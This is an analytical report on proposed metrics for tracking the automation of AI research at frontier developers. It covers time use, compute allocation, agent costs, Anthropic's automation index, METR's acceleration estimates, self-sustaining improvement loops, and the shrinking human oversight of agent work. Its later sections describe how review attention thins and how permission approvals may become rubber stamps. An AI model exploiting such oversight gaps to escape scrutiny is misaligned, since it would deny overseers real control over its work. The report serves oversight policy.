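Metric 8 measures how researchers spend their working time. Chan and colleagues propose software that monitors researchers' screens and uses AI to classify their activities. Some of these are traditional research work, such as writing code, designing experiments, interpreting results and reading papers. Others exist only because of AI, such as instructing agents, reviewing their output and working out why they went wrong. The company would report the average and median percentage of time spent on each activity. If researchers moved most of their hours from writing code to instructing and reviewing agents, that would be strong evidence of automation, of a kind that benchmarks cannot provide.

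The software does not yet exist in the proposed form, and many employees would dislike having it on their computers. It would also miss some of the work, since people think about research problems away from their computers. How employees divide their time can also change for other reasons, such as a shift in the company's priorities. And two people who each spend half their day reviewing AI work could be responsible for very different amounts of automated research. By mid-October, according to iXBT, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen.

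OpenAI has some indirect evidence of how its researchers' work has changed. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. The company also sorted its agents' output by type of work, measuring it in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Between January and August, output grew in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This is consistent with people still setting the direction, but token counts are a poor measure of planning, because an agent may need a million tokens to write and debug a program and only a few dozen to recommend dropping the project.

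### Headcount

If AI replaces researchers, a company will eventually need fewer of them. For metric 11, Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and seniority. They would exclude business, legal and marketing staff, and people who build products on top of finished models. Personnel departments already have most of these numbers, and outsiders can estimate some of them from LinkedIn.

A falling headcount would be late evidence of automation, though. As long as AI can do most research tasks but not all of them, the people who do the rest become more valuable, and a company may well hire more of them. For example, the amount of work that OpenAI documented on safety and on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) rose by 77% between January and September, through both new hires and transfers, while the use of agents surged. Headcount also depends on funding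 and the job market, so a company could dismiss a third of its researchers just because it had run out of money.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how unequal researchers' performance is, since people who use AI well may increasingly outperform those who do not. Performance is hard to measure, so they suggest indirect measures such as salaries, completed goals and computing budgets. Agent use at OpenAI has become more unequal. A researcher at the 90th percentile used about 7 times as much agent work, measured by price, as the median researcher in September, and nearly 10 times as much in October. These figures don't measure whether the heavy users also produced better research.

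OpenAI also surveyed 101 members of its research organisation on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, and a manager who had to choose which colleagues to lose might value the agents less.

### Computing power

Metric 12 is how a company divides its computing power among the main training of new models, later training stages, evaluation, experiments, its own use of finished models, and serving customers. Chan and colleagues regard a shift towards the company's own use of models as a sign of automation, especially if that use grows faster than service to customers. If both grow together, the company may simply be expanding.

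Chips are expensive, so companies track them closely, and they have to reserve them months ahead for large training runs. It is harder to decide what each job was for. Software could label the jobs on a cluster and sort the logs of agents in a similar way. Anthropic has already done something like this to measure its safety work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, and that the share was about 12% for the part of the research driven by AI. A single week may not be typical, but the figures show that a company can produce such a breakdown.

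Allocations also change for reasons unrelated to automation. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, and restricted work on it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips allotted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the training and experiments that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. An official who saw only the allocations might have mistaken the effect of a security rule for a change in research strategy. Efficiency gains can also reduce the computing power that agents use, even as automation grows. If agents do twice as much work but need only a quarter of the computing power for each task, their total use falls by half.

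### What agents cost compared with people

The capital share, metric 13, is a company's spending on computing power for research divided by its total research spending, including pay. As AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. Chan and colleagues consider it highly feasible to measure, because companies already track both figures for their budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research could make the shares comparable across companies. They warn that the share also rises when a company makes larger training runs, pays more for chips or wastes computing power.

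OpenAI's publications show how quickly spending on agents can grow. At the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the October rate, a year of 250 working days would come to $600,000. Inc. Russia reports that the leaders of the British AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister in November that OpenAI's agents had cost about twice as much at list prices in September as its researchers' pay, excluding stock.

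This ratio is larger because it values the agents at list prices, which may be far above what it costs OpenAI to run its own models, and leaves out stock, which can be a large part of what AI researchers earn. The table uses invented costs to show how much these choices matter. Researchers' pay is 100 million dollars a year, and the agents they use would cost 200 million at list prices but actually cost a third of that to run, about 67 million.

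| Costs included | Calculation | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, and agents at list price | 200 / 300 | 67% |
| Pay, and agents at true cost | 67 / 167 | 40% |
| Pay plus 100 million in stock, and agents at true cost | 67 / 267 | 25% |
| Pay and 700 million for training and experiments, no agents | 700 / 800 | 87.5% |
| The same, with agents at true cost | 767 / 867 | 88.5% |
| The same, with agents at list price | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |

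In the first three rows, the same people and agents do the same work, so the capital share falls from 67% to 25% only because the accounting changes. The last three rows are closer to Chan and colleagues' definition because they include computing power for training and experiments. In these rows the accounting hardly affects the share, but the share also rises by only 2.5 points when the company goes from using no agents to using agents worth twice its payroll. At a company that spends heavily on training, the capital share as defined could therefore fail to reflect most of the change in how much it uses agents. It would be much more useful if the company reported the cost of its agents separately, as the breakdown in metric 12 would allow.

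Spending on agents can also jump without a matching jump in the work they do. OpenAI's chart shows that the median researcher's daily spending stayed around $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison reproduced the chart and wondered what had caused the increase. Researchers may have given agents much more work, or they may have switched to a more expensive model. If staff move to a model that costs twice as much, spending doubles even if they give it the same work.

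### Shares of code

The measure that companies publish most often is the share of their code that AI writes. It is not one of the 14 metrics, but it is easy to count and publicize. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

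Even within Anthropic, the figure depends on which code one counts. The company's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of its code, but they included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines that went into production. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its system for tracing authorship has gaps and because the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. Google's 50% covers a far larger company, much of whose code has nothing to do with building AI models. These percentages therefore don't show that Anthropic has automated more of its AI research than Google has.

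AI's share of code can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost all written by hand, would now merge 800. If Claude writes 80% of those, the other 160 lines are still more than the engineer's entire output in 2024. At 90%, the remainder would be 80 lines. So a large part of Claude's code seems to be in addition to what people wrote before. Some of it is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, and the engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

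### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure the automation share more directly. It builds on work that Epoch AI published in June. Economists study automation with O\*NET, an American database that divides about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its tasks are too broad for AI research. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It also devised a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of a task AI does.

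To calculate the index, Anthropic reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages and documents, to see how its staff and Claude had done each piece of research and engineering. It used its own models to place the work on Epoch AI's scale, then calculated the share of work at each level. The table combines Epoch AI's definitions with the August results reported by Mint.

| Level | AI's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
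|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | None | Under 10% for levels 0 to 2 together |
| 1: marginal | Occasional help, such as looking something up | |
| 2: assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives and fully reviews | |
| 3: collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | 64% to 74% |
| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
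| 5: autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

Six months earlier, in February, less than 1% of the work had been at level 4. The "more than 90%" in many news reports is the total for levels 3 and 4, so it includes the 26%. News reports have also used looser terms than "leads". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 26% as work "driven by" Claude, which could suggest that Claude chose the projects. At level 4, a person still decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result.

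The index is the best attempt so far to measure AI's share of research across a whole company, because it covers all kinds of research work and separates levels of autonomy, but it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If a company upgrades the model that does the rating, part of any change in the index may come from the new model. The company could check this by having the new model rate the old records again. It could also have people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings.

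The line between levels 3 and 4 is another weakness. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective, and two careful raters could disagree about when "close direction" becomes supervision. If a lot of work was just below the line in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved much of it above the line, and the jump from under 1% to 26% would overstate the change in people's daily work. Publishing a full breakdown by level with every measurement would help show whether this happened.

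Calculating the percentage of work AI does also requires deciding how much each task counts. If AI leads eight one-hour tasks in a week and people lead two twenty-hour tasks, AI has led 80% of the tasks but only 17% of the hours. Weighting tasks by importance would give yet another answer, and nobody knows how to measure importance. The weighting matters most when AI can do nearly all the tasks. If AI could do 59 of 60 equally weighted tasks and only the choice of research direction still needed people, automating that last task would raise the index by less than two points, even though it might remove the main limit on AI progress. Epoch AI also based its list on how people work today, so the list could miss research that AI systems do in an entirely different way.

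### Comparing companies

OpenAI measures its agents' work in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. In mid-August, its research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October, according to iXBT, the figure was 5.7 per researcher, up from 0.5 at the start of the year. If automation is measured as the agents' share of all hours worked, these figures would make research at OpenAI 76% automated in August and 85% in October.

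That same month, Anthropic put the share of work led by Claude at 26%. The two companies' figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI was three times as automated. In an hour, an agent may do what would take a person a week, or it may produce only a failed attempt. Several agents may also try the same task in parallel. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", even people who manage projects, which affects the number of human hours. Anthropic would probably also score high on OpenAI's measure, since about 30,000 of its agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August.

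The two companies are closer to a common measure than these numbers make it seem. OpenAI used Epoch AI's task groups to sort its agents' output, and Anthropic used Epoch AI's levels to rate autonomy. If both used the same list of tasks, the same levels and the same weight for each task, a government could begin to compare them. Someone would still need to check that raters at both companies applied the categories in the same way.

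None of these shares would show who came up with the ideas behind a new model. When OpenAI asked its specialists about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the core ideas still came mostly from people. According to iXBT, researchers who work on safety and the later stages of training said people came up with all of them. Those who work on the main training had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. These recollections are subjective, and researchers have some reason to remember an idea as their own. A company could get better evidence by recording, whenever it adopts a change for a main training run, whether a person or an agent first proposed it.

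## Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up because of it

AI can do most of a company's research without making progress much faster. Agents may spend time on work that nobody would otherwise have done, or finish their part quickly and then wait for available chips or a person's decision. Acceleration is the ratio of the actual rate of AI progress to the rate there would have been without AI doing research. Companies can measure the actual rate with some error, but nobody can observe the other rate, so every estimate of acceleration depends on assumptions.

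### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast agents could not raise the speed-up above 5, because the other 20% of the work would take as long as before.

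Research also needs chips for experiments, and faster labour does not create more of them. Economists often assume that output depends on the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If labour becomes 3.6 times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress then speeds up by the square root of 3.6, or 1.9. The square root is a middle assumption about how well labour can replace computing power, for example by designing experiments that need fewer chips. Other assumptions give different results:

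| How well labour can replace computing power | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Completely (ordinary average of the two) | 2.3 |
| Partly (square root of each) | 1.9 |
| Poorly (harmonic average) | 1.6 |
| Not at all | 1.0 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from companies' past choices, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive. They also doubt that anyone knows the right formula, since nobody understands well how AI researchers differ from human ones.

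People also dispute the assumption that the mix of tasks stays the same. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. Its researchers could then spend most of their time on the few decisions left to them and each steer far more work, so the formula would underestimate the speed-up. But AI also creates new work, such as checking its output. If that takes 10% of the project's original time, the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6, even before considering chips.

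### Computing power for a given result

Metric 5 on Chan and colleagues' list measures progress more directly. A company reports how much less computing power it needs each year to reach a fixed score, ideally for both training and running a model. If it needs half as much as last year, efficiency has doubled. Companies can calculate partial figures from past training runs, but a full estimate may require training extra models just for the comparison.

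Efficiency gains multiply, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If efficiency normally triples in a year, it would rise ninefold at double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of the normal rate for the whole process of developing a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Measured this way, the second pace is 1.8 times the first. Two teams using different methods can therefore disagree by almost as much as the effect a government wants to detect, so companies would have to stick to one method.

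The result also depends on the size of the models compared. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about thirty times larger. A company could therefore appear to have discovered something when it had only trained a larger model. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best performance a company can achieve. Scoring 50% on a test could take less computing power every year while the best score stayed at 75%.

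### Capability indices

Single tests quickly become too easy, so researchers combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, puts the results of 37 benchmarks on one scale, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The points have no natural meaning, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power for training, or using it ten times as efficiently, adds about 15 points.

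An example shows how long it takes to notice a change in pace. Suppose the index normally rises 3.75 points a quarter (15 points a year) and would rise 7.5 points a quarter at double the pace. Suppose also that the measured gain has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 points, and that an official picks whichever pace is closer to the measurement.

| Period | Gain at normal pace | Gain at double pace | Difference divided by error | Chance of picking the wrong pace |
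|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3.75 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Two quarters | 7.5 | 15 | 3.75 | 3% |

After one quarter, the official would be wrong about one time in six. After two, the difference between normal and doubled progress is twice as large, but the measurement error stays the same because the gain depends only on the first and last scores. If each quarter added an independent error, the chance of a mistake after two quarters would be higher, at 9%. Waiting two quarters, however, would allow a normal year's worth of progress at the doubled pace. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the pace rose by only 30%, the official would still be wrong 13% of the time after a full year.

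METR's study of Anthropic is the best attempt at such a measurement. It used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, and included unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR had a year of data and access to internal scores, yet the upper end of the interval is almost twice the lower.

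That interval covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result varied from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, and came to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

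METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's staff disagreed about some of this, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish broadly accepted the findings, writing in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

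### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates how long a task can be, in human time, before the model's success rate drops to 50%. Researchers also calculate the time horizon for an 80% success rate, which gives a shorter figure that is more useful in practice.

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic writes that the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. By this measure, progress is 1.75 times as fast as before, which is close to METR's result from the index.

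The measure has since reached its limit. METR could only say that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because METR has to find people with the right skills and pay them for days of work. Until METR has enough of these tasks, models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours could look much the same, so the measure is least useful for the models with the longest horizons, which matter most.

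People also disagree about what the horizon means for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. Benchmarks need a clear pass or fail, so their designers choose tidy tasks. OpenAI's figures support Naam on the length of the horizon. In October, its agents completed only 46% of real tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most.

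Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is weaker evidence, because researchers may have delegated harder tasks as the models improved. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid that problem.

### Comparisons with and without AI

A controlled experiment can directly measure how much AI helps people. For metric 2, Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. If AI alone did best, companies would have a reason to take people out of the work. If mixed teams did best, people would still be contributing, either by checking the AI's work or by doing separate parts, depending on the rules of the experiment. Such experiments require skilled participants, who are expensive, and the results are hard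 to compare over time because the participants differ.

The most famous experiment of this kind is now mostly of historical interest because it tested the tools of early 2025, before coding agents were in wide use. METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

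METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses newer data on how much AI speeds up programmers. The data suggest a speed-up but are too uncertain for a firm figure, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI. If they leave out the tasks on which AI would help them most, the experiment underestimates AI's benefit. This problem will get worse as AI improves.

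A company could avoid making anyone work without AI by comparing a new model with the previous one. It could give a new internal model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month early, then compare what the two halves achieved. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of the productivity gained from extra capabilities, and a staggered introduction would be a relatively cheap way to run one. A month may be too short for much research to produce results, so the company might have to combine data from several models.

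Existing comparisons between AI alone and people alone give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely succeed at complex debugging. Averaging the two results would hide the weakness in debugging, which is the one most likely to hold up a whole project.

### What staff believe

Metric 6 is the easiest to collect, because a company only has to ask its researchers how much faster AI makes them. Chan and colleagues suggest asking about each kind of task separately, and about hours saved as well as percentages. If capabilities teams consistently reported larger gains than safety teams, that would be an early sign that safety research was falling behind.

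In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated around 12 times, about double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff had given them little thought and a speedup for individual employees is not the same as a speedup for the company.

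A twelvefold gain for individuals can be compatible with a doubled pace for the company. The formula above would give an overall speed-up of 1.9 if people had in mind only the work they do with AI, that work was 80% of the total, and progress depended equally on labour and a fixed number of chips. The match with METR's result is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much smaller the company's speed-up can be than the individual gain.

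A larger problem is that people are poor judges of their own speed, as METR's programmers demonstrated. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions and the difficulty of judging one's own speed accurately. People may also get used to a tool and stop noticing how much it helps, or forget to count a task that AI has taken over completely. Self-reported gains are lower outside Anthropic, at 1.4 to 2 times in METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

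Staff surveys are still worth running because they are quick and can reveal changes that no one thought to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more useful approach, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help determine which row of the first table applies.

### Finding the cause

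Even a well-measured rise in the pace of progress need not come from automated research, because companies are also adding chips, staff and data. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the workforce of frontier developers two- to threefold. Epoch AI believes that its index began to rise faster in early 2024, a year before Anthropic released its coding agent. Something other than agents doing research must have caused most of that earlier acceleration.

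Observers could also miss a large contribution from AI when the pace of progress is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help.

Training compute, at least, can be separated out if companies report it. Suppose it grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, for a combined improvement of 13.5-fold. At double the pace, the combined improvement would be 13.5 squared, or about 182-fold. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold, efficiency has to improve about 40-fold a year, which is 3.4 times its old pace. So if Anthropic's overall pace doubled while its training compute kept growing as before, either improvement in everything else sped up by much more than a factor of two or the index exaggerates the gains. This assumes that better methods are equally useful at every scale, which the transformer comparison gives some reason to doubt.

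METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors had probably contributed to the first part in late 2025. Hyperdimensional mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who criticise the lack of published evidence or point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its capabilities.

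Both sides could be right about computing power, because a company also uses chips for purposes other than training its final models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. A company that doubled its chips for experiments could speed up its research without changing how fast its training compute grows. METR may have ruled this out, but outsiders cannot tell because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

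Cause matters in practice because Anthropic's own threshold concerns progress attributable to AI. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

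Later estimates also varied. In September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's estimate of 1.9 times was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's findings and still say that AI has not doubled the pace of progress. By early November, however, Anthropic had disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

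A government should be wary of any rule that depends on whether such a number is 1.9 or 2.1. It would learn more if a company separately reported the total change in pace, the growth of each input and its own estimate of AI's contribution, so that others could redo that estimate.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

An acceleration could be real and still depend on a growing supply of chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would become self-sustaining, so that AI progress would keep getting faster even if those supplies stopped growing. They follow one improvement around the loop and multiply three quantities:

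1. How much efficiency improves when research effort increases. This is the ratio r from the discussion of an intelligence explosion. They set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year.
2. How much research effort increases when the models gain one index point. This is the least known of the three.
3. How many index points the models gain when efficiency improves. Their estimate is 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

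If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. With these values, the second quantity must be at least 0.15, meaning each extra index point must make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI helped engineers. If research has become four times as productive since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March, the gain is about 9% per point. That would give the loop about 60% of the strength it needs for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they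 also think the effect per point has been growing, so they do not rule out such an acceleration soon.

The conclusion depends on r. Chan, Winter and colleagues used estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which would lower the required gain per point to between 13% and 8%, so the 9% might already be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than before and efficiency is not keeping up, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

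Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop that weak would mean AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of progress costs more than the one before.

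METR's November study weakens the last of Naam's points, at least for Anthropic. It is also evidence of how strong the loop is, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still increase the pace. If the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself, each gain leads to another half as large. Together these gains add up to twice the first one, so the pace could eventually double and stay there. At the strength Naam calculates, the loop would raise the pace by only 11% to 25%. If Anthropic's pace has almost doubled and AI is the main reason, the loop is probably stronger than he thinks, but it could still be too weak to sustain itself.

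A self-sustaining acceleration might also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If a program uses chips at 50% of their possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Once the easy parts are nearly perfect, the parts that AI cannot improve limit the whole. METR found no major bottlenecks at Anthropic, but that finding covers only the next 12 months. METR was not confident in it, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. It would therefore help to know which kinds of improvement the agents are finding. A series of faster programs would suggest a spurt, while better basic designs would suggest that the acceleration could last longer.

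Companies could supply much of the data for a better estimate without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on efficiency growth, the computing power used to train each new model, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI for research. They found no public data on how that spending is split.

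## Measuring whether people still understand and check the work

As research speeds up, a company has more work to check and less time to check it. Chan and colleagues consider both the oversight gap, which is the checking the work needs minus the checking it gets, and the company's oversight capacity, which is how much checking it could do.

Suppose a week of agents' work needs 100 hours of checking, and the people who understand it have 80 hours available but spend only 50. More reviewers or better tools could supply 20 of the 50 missing hours. The company already has the other 30 but spends them on something else, perhaps because it wants to release a model soon, so hiring would not help with those.

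Real companies cannot measure the gap this neatly. A reviewer can learn a lot from an hour of review or very little, and people disagree about how much checking is enough, since it costs money and slows research. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether the need for checking is rising or falling rather than how large it is.

### More output and thinner review

Automation can widen the gap between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets, by increasing output and causing people to lose expertise. It can also narrow the gap by producing more complete logs. Faster progress increases the need for checking because each decision has larger consequences, while AI that made fewer mistakes than people would reduce that need.

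Some evidence suggests that expertise suffers when people use AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Experienced researchers may lose less, but Daniel Selsam of OpenAI has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

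The volume of work is also growing much faster than any company could hire reviewers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At Anthropic, human code review is already the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of less thorough review in open-source AI projects, where anyone can read the reviewers' comments. They covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without detectable AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as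 before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because the growth figure is a median for regular contributors, while the comment rates cover a wider group.

The share of changes that received any human review hardly moved, staying at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use. A company that reported only the share of code that people reviewed could therefore miss the decline in attention. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved, and review inside a frontier developer may work differently.

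AI reviewers can make up for some of the lost attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis that found AI-assisted review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's public service. These bugs had all passed the checks in use at the time, so catching a third would be a real gain. But an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code.

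### Decisions and permissions

For metric 7, the people responsible for high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model, would fill in a short survey about AI's part in each decision. Chan and colleagues suggest asking whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the decision memo, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or pointed out a risk that changed the decision. The survey would also ask how crucial AI's part was and how people checked it. A company could add these questions to the approval forms it already uses.

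If AI takes a larger part in such decisions, its mistakes can do more damage and people need to check it more closely. But the answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputation. A single total would also mix good and bad developments, because it would rise both when AI flags more risks that make managers reconsider and when managers approve more of AI's recommendations without reading them. The company should therefore report each kind of involvement separately, along with how often people rejected AI's advice.

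Metric 14 is a list of what AI may do and what approval it needs, for example to change production code, start a training run, release a model or access sensitive data. Companies that use research agents must already set these permissions, so the main work is to collect them from different teams and keep the list up to date. A longer list of actions that need no approval suggests more automation and a greater need for other checks. It can also mean the company has found AI reliable at those actions.

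The list describes policy, which may differ from practice. Managers may grant exceptions easily, or a person may approve every request within seconds. Approval records would help an inspector detect this. If staff approved 10,000 requests in a month and refused none, either the agents' requests were excellent or nobody was really considering them. The inspector could find out which by examining a random sample.

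### Defects by level of review

Metric 9 comes closest to measuring the gap. A company would randomly sample AI-made work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring a training run. For each item, it would record how closely people reviewed it, whether AI helped them review it, and any defects found, including how serious they were and when they were found. If defects become more common, the gap has probably widened. If that happens even though people are reviewing the work as closely as before, the work itself probably needs more checking than it used to.

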